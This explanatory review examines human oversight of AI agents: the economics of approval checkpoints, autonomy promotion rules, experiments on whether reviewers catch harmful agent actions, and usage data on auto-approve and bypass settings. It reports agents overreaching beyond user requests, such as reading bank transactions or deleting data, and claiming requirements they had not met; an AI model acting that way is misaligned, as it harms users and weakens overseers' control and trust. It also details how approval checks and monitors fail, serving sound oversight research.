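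People can also miss errors that aren't visible in the result they are shown. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone misses many agent errors, and that testing before launch can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working. This supports keeping human oversight, but it also gives reason to doubt that an approval button provides much of it.

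Finally, human review produces corrections that a company can use to improve the agent, and it keeps reviewers in practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving some decisions for people for both reasons. A company that removes a checkpoint because it costs 25 cents too much may lose more than that later if something goes wrong and nobody remembers how to do the work.

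### How many clean reviews are enough

A company that has never caught its agent making a harmful payment still can't assume that *p* is zero. It can, however, work out how large *p* might be. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

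Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an agent errs less than once in 1,000 actions, a company needs about 3,000 reviewed actions without an error. If one error turns up, the company needs about 4,700 reviewed actions in total. The first stage of Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions is 100 cases long. If all 100 were free of errors, they would show only that the error rate is below about 3%.

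The rule also shows how much evidence a company needs before it removes a checkpoint. Reviewers catch harmful actions at a rate of *p* × *h*, and review stops paying when that rate falls below *c*/*L*. A run of *n* reviews in which they catch nothing puts the rate below 3/*n*. The company therefore needs about 3 × *L*/*c* reviews without a catch. For a 50-cent review:

| Loss from one harmful action | Catch rate at which review breaks even | Reviews needed without a catch | Time at 100 reviews a day |
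|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| $500 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| $5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| $500,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years |

The evidence needed grows in proportion to the loss. Jarmak reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. If an action's failures are rare but serious, an agent may never earn wider autonomy over it, even if every outcome so far has been good, because the company can't observe enough cases.

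A clean record also goes out of date. Jarmak points out that a record from one model version or set of prompts describes only that configuration. Even if the agent stays the same, a change in conditions can make its record outdated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent tested in normal markets. A severe market disruption invalidates that evidence, so the system might cut the agent's position limits or require human approval until it again has evidence that applies. The paper's own tests used a simulated broker.

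### A promotion rule, step by step

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives one of the more exact rules for promoting an agent, meaning raising its autonomy level. Weber and Taneja work at a company called Pheo and built the rule into their own control software. An agent has a separate level for each skill. It begins by watching people work, and a person can then admit it to L0, where a supervisor reviews every draft. At L1, a person approves each output before it has any outside effect. At L2, the agent acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

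For each promotion after L0, the company follows these steps:

1. It divides the agent's outputs for one skill into windows of equal length that don't overlap.
2. It calculates the correction rate for each window, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct.
3. It checks that the latest rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier (condition C1).
4. It checks that the latest rate is at or below a fixed limit (C2).
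5. If it has a reliable automatic quality scorer, it checks that enough of the window's outputs score above a threshold (Q1).
6. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system automatically demotes the agent as soon as the correction rate exceeds a second limit or incoming cases differ too much from those the agent has handled before. To regain its previous level, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

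Weber and Taneja give no values for the limits. Suppose the online shop uses windows of 100 refunds, a promotion limit of 5% and a demotion limit of 10%, and has no quality scorer. The agent starts at L1. Once it reaches L2, staff check its refunds after payment so the shop can keep counting corrections.

| Window | Corrections per 100 | Three windows earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | – | Stays at L1 |
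| 2 | 11 | – | Stays at L1 |
| 3 | 8 | – | Stays at L1 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | Passes C1, fails C2 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | Passes both; a manager promotes it to L2 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | Stays at L2 |
| 7 | 12 | 6 | The system demotes it to L1 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | Fails both |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | Fails C1, passes C2 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 | Passes both; a manager promotes it to L2 |

Window 9 shows a flaw in C1. The agent is within the limit but has to wait because it did slightly better three windows earlier. An agent with no corrections at all could never pass, since its rate can't fall below zero. The shop could fix this by waiving C1 for any agent that stays well under the limit.

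An agent can also meet the limit by chance. With four corrections in 100 refunds, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. An agent with a true rate of 8% would meet the 5% limit in about 18% of windows of that size, and it gets another try in each new window. With windows of 1,000 refunds, it would almost never pass. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which a second AI model judged the quality of outputs, but they didn't test whether the promotion rule picks the right agents.

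### Other rules for promotion and demotion

Most proposals favour staged autonomy, though *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets no thresholds for it. The more specific proposals differ on what counts as evidence.

Bara's rule guards better against promoting an agent because of a short lucky streak. An agent must spend at least three work cycles at the first level, five at the second and eight at the third, with an acceptable error rate and no critical errors. With two-week cycles, it would need at least 32 weeks to reach the top. Demotion is immediate after a critical error or two consecutive cycles above the error limit, and any team member can trigger it without approval. Bara also caps an agent's level according to the harm an error could do. If the consequences are severe, people review every output, however good the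 agent's record. The thresholds are Bara's own estimates and still need a field test.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, also give each of an agent's skills its own trust level. In their example, a sales agent qualifies leads with full autonomy but can only draft contract terms, never send them. Only a person can raise a skill's level, while a fixed program can lower it after a serious failure. The agent can't edit its own trust levels, and ordinary code checks them each time it tries to act on an outside system. Larsen and Moghaddam say less about promotion than Weber and Taneja do, and leave open how results should raise a skill's level.

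For coding agents, *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) bases promotion on proof that the work was checked. It proposes five levels, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, each with an evidence gate, a set of measurements the agent must meet first. One measurement is the share of tasks the agent marked complete where an independent check, such as a test, ran after the agent's last edit. The paper proposes requiring at least 95% before agents may run sessions that build on each other's work. In 45 real sessions by one developer, the share was 42.2%. That is a lenient count, because the prototype included checks that ran and failed.

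An evidence gate depends less on a reviewer's attention than a correction rate does, but it works only where a test exists, such as checking that code compiles. A program can't easily determine whether a scratched table counts as damaged.

A looser rule is to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. Jarmak traces this figure to a practitioner's article that reports no measurements to support it. At that rate, people still change or reject one proposal in 20. If each intervention saves $20, a review saves $1 on average, so a checkpoint that costs 50 cents per review is still worth keeping. Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action, since hundreds of successful server restarts don't show whether an agent can safely replace passwords. The company should also count corrected proposals separately from those approved unchanged. Otherwise,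 an agent could get a perfect score even if a reviewer had to correct every database query before approving it.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) provides rare evidence from live use. Malik, who works at Microsoft's Azure Networking division, describes agents that repair faults in a cloud network. To move up a level, the agents must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, automatic reversals and human overrides. The system demotes agents only for the category of incident in which failures rise, but if failures rise in every category, all the agents can go back to giving advice.

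Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person, take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases and have caused no harm visible to customers. Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much the promotion rule contributed. A network is also a favourable place to try staged autonomy, because faults are frequent and the system can quickly test whether a repair worked and usually reverse it if it didn't.

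### A good agent or an inattentive reviewer

Under any rule that counts human corrections, an agent can look reliable because its reviewer misses errors, a weakness Weber and Taneja acknowledge. The shop's records would show a 4% correction rate if the agent erred 5% of the time and the reviewer caught 80% of the errors, but also if the agent erred 40% of the time and the reviewer caught 10%.

A tiring reviewer can make an agent appear to improve. Suppose the agent keeps making ten errors per 100 refunds while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, 60% and then 50% over four windows. The shop records nine, eight, six and then five corrections per 100 refunds. By the fourth window the agent passes both C1 and C2, although its error rate has not changed.

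The rule of three has this problem as well, because reviewers can miss errors. If they catch 13.6% of errors, 3,000 clean reviews put the true error rate below about 1 in 136, not 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 22,000 clean reviews. A long run of clean reviews can therefore justify removing a checkpoint that isn't working, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

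The usual proposal is for the company to add faulty cases to the work awaiting approval, without telling reviewers which ones, and measure how many they catch. *HAIF* and *The Digital Apprentice* both recommend this, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. The system must stop a planted case from taking effect if a reviewer approves it.

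Suppose the shop plants 50 bad refunds and its reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If the agent's recorded correction rate is 4%, its true error rate is probably nearer 4% ÷ 0.6, or 6.7%. With only 50 cases, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, which puts the error rate between about 5.4% and 8.9%. That whole range is above a 5% limit, so a shop with that limit should not promote the agent yet.

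Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. If those are more obvious than the agent's real mistakes, the shop will overrate its reviewers. Reviewers may also read more carefully when one case in 20 is bad than when one in 1,000 is. That would distort the measurement, but the extra care might be worth having for its own sake. Bara expects checks like these to be among the first things teams drop under pressure. A company can also watch for signs of overload, such as approvals per hour and time spent on each, and slow the agents down or add reviewers when the load passes a set limit.

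### What the theories predict

Apart from Malik's report, these are models and proposals that describe what companies should do more than what they do. Jarmak's method for widening autonomy rests on one practitioner article and one controlled study. Reavis's estimate that most organisations decide case by case suggests that few follow a written promotion rule. Still, each theory has implications that adoption data could test.

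If companies follow the cost model, they will first remove checkpoints where mistakes cost little, then raise agents' limits as the agents improve. If a careful clerk does the review for 50 cents, a tenfold fall in the agent's error rate would raise the break-even loss from about $556 to about $5,560. Good automated checks would speed this up. Companies would keep checkpoints mainly for large or irreversible actions, and where liability makes an approval valuable even if the approver doesn't read what they approve.

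The models of fatigue and of spreading errors suggest that companies will review a carefully chosen minority of actions over the long term. Full autonomy would remain uncommon even for agents whose average action isn't worth checking.

The rule of three implies that volume matters as much as risk. A company could remove the checkpoints on refunds and password resets within weeks, but it might need years to collect enough evidence to remove one on a task that comes up twice a month. Companies may also remove checkpoints more slowly than the agents' error rates justify. In the controlled study that Jarmak cites, developers who didn't understand what an agent was doing were reluctant to give it more autonomy, even as it became more capable.

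Under promotion rules with automatic demotion, agents should often move down as well as up. If a company has 30 skills at the highest level and each has a 2% chance of demotion in any quarter, the chance of at least one demotion within a year is about 91%. If such rules became common, routine demotions alone could affect more than the 40% of enterprises in Gartner's forecast.

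## Experiments on whether human approval catches harmful actions

In experiments published in 2026, human reviewers caught between about 14% and 76% of harmful actions. The reviewers had different tasks and amounts of information, and they encountered harmful actions at very different rates. These differences affect what the results mean for a company.

### Anthropic's test of single commands

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments and published it in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would become the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of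 the agent's real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check alone caught 800 commands and people alone caught 6, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
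|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check and a person together would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone and 143 for a person alone.

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 116 misses could be repeats of the same two or three commands, and people might do better on other kinds of mistake.

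The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for some of the decline. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

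The evidence has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check rejected during the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the check, fills part of that gap. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. *Measuring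 the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found that when requests were ambiguous, the check missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported.

A low catch rate for individual commands also doesn't show that people would be equally careless when reviewing a plan, since Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual commands.

### Approving everyday actions

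People did much better in an experiment outside coding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the US who don't work in software. Yan worked alone, without a sponsor or a formal ethics review. Each participant supervised an agent through the same scripted day of simulated email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

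Participants who were asked to approve or block all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model let 8 necessary actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9%. The difference is small for groups of 34 and 44 people, but there is no sign that cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 made people more careful. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so participants may not have had time to tire.

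A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked them about. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach overall, although they felt about as much in control as the other groups.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group asked to approve or reject every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome it. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

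A reviewer may also lack the information to make a good decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent built the file.

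In one experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
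| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last screen stated what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Each decision took 17 seconds longer with the last screen than with the short description, which would cost about 14 cents at $30 an hour. The last screen didn't help with every kind of problem. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest screens.

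Uninformative prompts also cause problems in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and linked 31 of them to prompts that people couldn't properly evaluate. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does.

### Reviewing finished work

Some companies let an agent finish a task before a person checks the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions stated that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

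Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect than on those where they didn't, 10.8 minutes against 5.8.

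Better displays can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. In the first study, participants asked the agent to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

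The researchers then built a display that listed a task's requirements, marked which ones the agent claimed to have met and stated its assumptions. They compared it with the original display in a study of 12 people, each of whom judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the original. The new display put green ticks beside requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met, which may have contributed to that confidence.

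| Experiment | What people reviewed | How often something was wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Single coding commands | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with hidden defects | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished web research | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Yan, approving every action | Everyday actions | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
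| Hossain and colleagues | Office and purchasing requests | Half of the requests | 45% to 76% |

People caught the smallest share of harmful actions in the experiments where those actions were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but the pattern is a good reason to doubt that people at a company would catch 60% or more. If one payment in 1,000 is harmful, a clerk might approve payments for days without seeing a bad one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks, and this criticism applies to every row of this table.

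### Complacency and algorithm aversion

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems and use automated advice. Complacency, or poor monitoring of a system that usually works, appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A developer trying to finish a feature while approval prompts keep appearing is in that situation. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the aid doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong.

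Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. A company therefore can't count on fixing a weak checkpoint by telling reviewers to concentrate or by adding a second approver. Expertise still helps, as the advanced programmers showed, because a reviewer has to recognise an error to catch it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that an approver must remember the agent's plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces do little to help with this.

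A visible mistake can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and overall participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

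People can also react too strongly to a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. "Algorithm aversion" means this reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err.

Complacency and algorithm aversion could both occur at the same company. If an agent's errors stay hidden, managers may give it more autonomy than its performance justifies. If it makes one embarrassing error in public, they may restore human approval even though the staff make more errors than the agent. Companies' decisions about an agent's autonomy may therefore depend as much on which errors people see as on how many there are. Applying algorithm aversion to these decisions is an inference, because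 Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people choose between forecasters, not how they supervise agents.

### Replacing checkpoints or moving them

These experiments could be read as support for replacing routine human approval with automated checks. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught almost nothing that the check missed. Yan's results also give this view some support. The model in the second group identified all seven overreaching actions, but participants then approved almost half of them. A system that blocked those actions without asking would have stopped all seven.

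It would also have blocked 3 of the 11 actions the user needed, whereas the participants let nearly all the necessary actions through. The model made one decision per action, so the test had only 18 cases. A company also needs a check that works on its own kind of task. Anthropic's results for coding commands don't show how well a check would detect fraudulent refunds, and a company that removed its reviewers before measuring this could lose the only protection it had.

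The results could also mean that companies should keep human approval but ask for it less often and at better-chosen points. Anthropic's testers had to judge a stream of mostly routine commands, which is close to the worst case for human attention. People may take more care over rarer requests. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people supervise recordings of a web agent on sites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants almost always examined the agent's explicit requests for confirmation, such as before placing an order, but tended to accept what it did between those requests. Compared with working alone, people who supervised the agent avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often, 4 equally often and 2 less often. They also paid less attention to parts of the page that the agent wasn't using.

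The placement of checks also affects how long a task takes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models where to place checkpoints within a task by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work that follows it. In a test with 48 people, a few well-placed checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but the extra checks made the task slightly slower when the mistake came late. The experiment measured time, not harm, and assumed that the agent could redo its work. An irreversible action has to be checked beforehand, however long the check takes.

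Reducing the number of prompts has less support. It made no visible difference in Yan's short sessions, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. The evidence is better for giving reviewers more information, though Hossain and colleagues tested this on people for whom every other request was unsafe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major platforms already let reviewers do more than approve or reject. For example, Amazon's agent service can let a person change the details of an action before it runs.

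The case for replacing human approval with an automated check is stronger for frequent, low-stakes commands, provided the company has tested the check on similar work. The experiments offer less guidance on large or irreversible actions, because none tested experienced staff reviewing a few important decisions in their own field.

Whether checkpoints last or companies keep widening agents' autonomy, people would approve fewer actions than they do when an agent asks about every step. To tell the two forecasts apart, researchers would therefore need to know whether a person still approves the large and irreversible actions.

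## What usage records show about the autonomy people grant

In the experiments, researchers chose the task and planted the errors, whereas usage records show how closely people supervise agents in their own work. Most of the published records come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code and has an interest in showing that people can safely let it run for longer.

### Two sets of records

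Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude models into their own software. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent ran and when the user interrupted. From the API, it sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message. It can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it can't see how they add up to a finished task.

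Both sources have gaps. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming. The API covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only part of each customer's system. If a shop's agent proposes a refund through the API and a supervisor approves it in the shop's own software, Anthropic's records may show no supervisor. For privacy reasons, Claude classifies the records, and Anthropic's researchers can't read the underlying data to check the results. Neither source covers agents that run on other companies' models.

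### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent run without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

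Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because a user who approves every step can steer the agent by rejecting one and rarely needs to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more harmful actions.

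It is also unclear how far experience changes people's behaviour. The figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on auto-approve from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some new users may have wanted auto-approve but not yet changed the setting.

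The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, leaving the user little to supervise, and that length barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly from mid-January. Anthropic suggests the decline occurred because new users, who doubled the user base between January and mid-February, changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed stable, so the growth came from a small number of very long turns rather than a general move towards longer ones.

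The agent also limits its own autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. A user who auto-approves every action may therefore still make some of the important decisions, if the agent asks about them.

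### What agents do through the API

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Claude counted a human as in the loop if it saw signs of a person's involvement in the surrounding text, even if no one had approved the action.

When Anthropic checked these classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement, but it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for a user's instruction. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Reviews that take place in a customer's own software would raise the true figure, but nobody outside those companies can count them.

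People were less involved in harder work. They appeared to have some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a company that requires approval for every action may find the rule hardest to follow on its most ambitious projects.

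Only 0.8% of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The figure is low partly because software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and programmers can undo most edits. The sampling method also favours long jobs, because an agent that makes 200 small edits counts 200 times, while one that sends a single refund counts once. For an agent that mainly pays refunds, the irreversible share could be far higher.

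Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 and 7.7. These scores are mainly useful for comparing activities. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

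### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic argues that its records show a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, companies could widen agents' permissions considerably without waiting for better models.

Part of the evidence for this argument is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic infers that users were gradually learning to trust abilities the models already had. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Finally, it compares its records with a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly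 five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic itself says that METR's five hours and the 42 minutes aren't directly comparable. The five hours is how long a person would need for the task, and the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent working about seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 42 minutes, so both figures could describe the same work. If it worked ten times as fast, a 42-minute turn would contain seven hours of human work, and there would be no apparent overhang. METR's figure is also for tasks the agent fails half the time, in a test where failure has no consequences. A company that needed an agent to succeed 95% of the time would have to give it easier tasks.

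The staff figures don't show an overhang either. If people intervened less because the agent had improved, their use of it was keeping pace with its abilities. The steady growth in turn length is better evidence of one, but users may adopt new models gradually, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which smooths out jumps. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same chart shows a dip in early 2026 and then a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. If the new model caused the rebound, capability influenced turn length more than Anthropic's argument suggests.

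Capability has grown a great deal since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by March 2026 METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' capabilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If the longest turns in Claude Code still lasted 45 minutes, an agent would have to work 16 times as fast as a person to complete a 12-hour task in one turn. That makes an overhang more likely than it was in February, but Anthropic's data on turn lengths end in early 2026, and users have changed their habits since.

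Any overhang is probably largest on tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent may therefore have much more unused ability on a programming task with good tests than when it has to decide whether a scratched table counts as damaged.

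A better test would count how often people stop or correct an agent that would have succeeded anyway. In nearly a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's records, people gave the agent context or corrections, so at least some of the supervision was probably necessary.

### Approval and bypass rates in mid-2026

Anthropic published newer records in August 2026, when it announced the change to Claude Code's default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

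Anthropic sees the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. But if 3% of an agent's proposed actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The experiment in which testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands is stronger evidence.

Many of the rejections in the 39% were probably requests for a different approach and had nothing to do with danger. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user manual for these settings, a person who doesn't accept a plan can tell the agent what to change and have it keep planning. Still, people clearly engage more with a plan than with the commands that follow. Plans appear less often than command prompts, and they arrive while the person is still thinking about what they want.

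Many users had also set up Claude Code to show fewer prompts. One way is to create an allow-rule, which lets it run certain commands without asking.

| What users did | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions |

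Some rules permit only a narrow action, such as running one particular test, while others allow almost anything. If a user lets the agent run any Python program, for example, the agent can write a program that deletes files and then run it. Anthropic reports that 5% had allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Nearly half of users had effectively removed the checkpoint on commands if the shares are of all users, or about a quarter if they are only of those with a rule. Anthropic also says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

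Bypass mode goes further and turns off almost all prompts and safety checks. It can be reasonable on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable, but Anthropic doesn't report how many bypassed sessions ran on one. The 25% also can't be compared directly with the auto-approve rates from February, because a session can run without manual approval under other settings too.

### Harm in flagged sessions

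The August announcement also includes the only published comparison of harm in real use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those whose account holders had agreed to share their data. A model then rated how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. For example, deleting rows from a live database would score 7 out of 10 for severity.

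Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic found that the rate was lower with the automated check at every severity level it tested.

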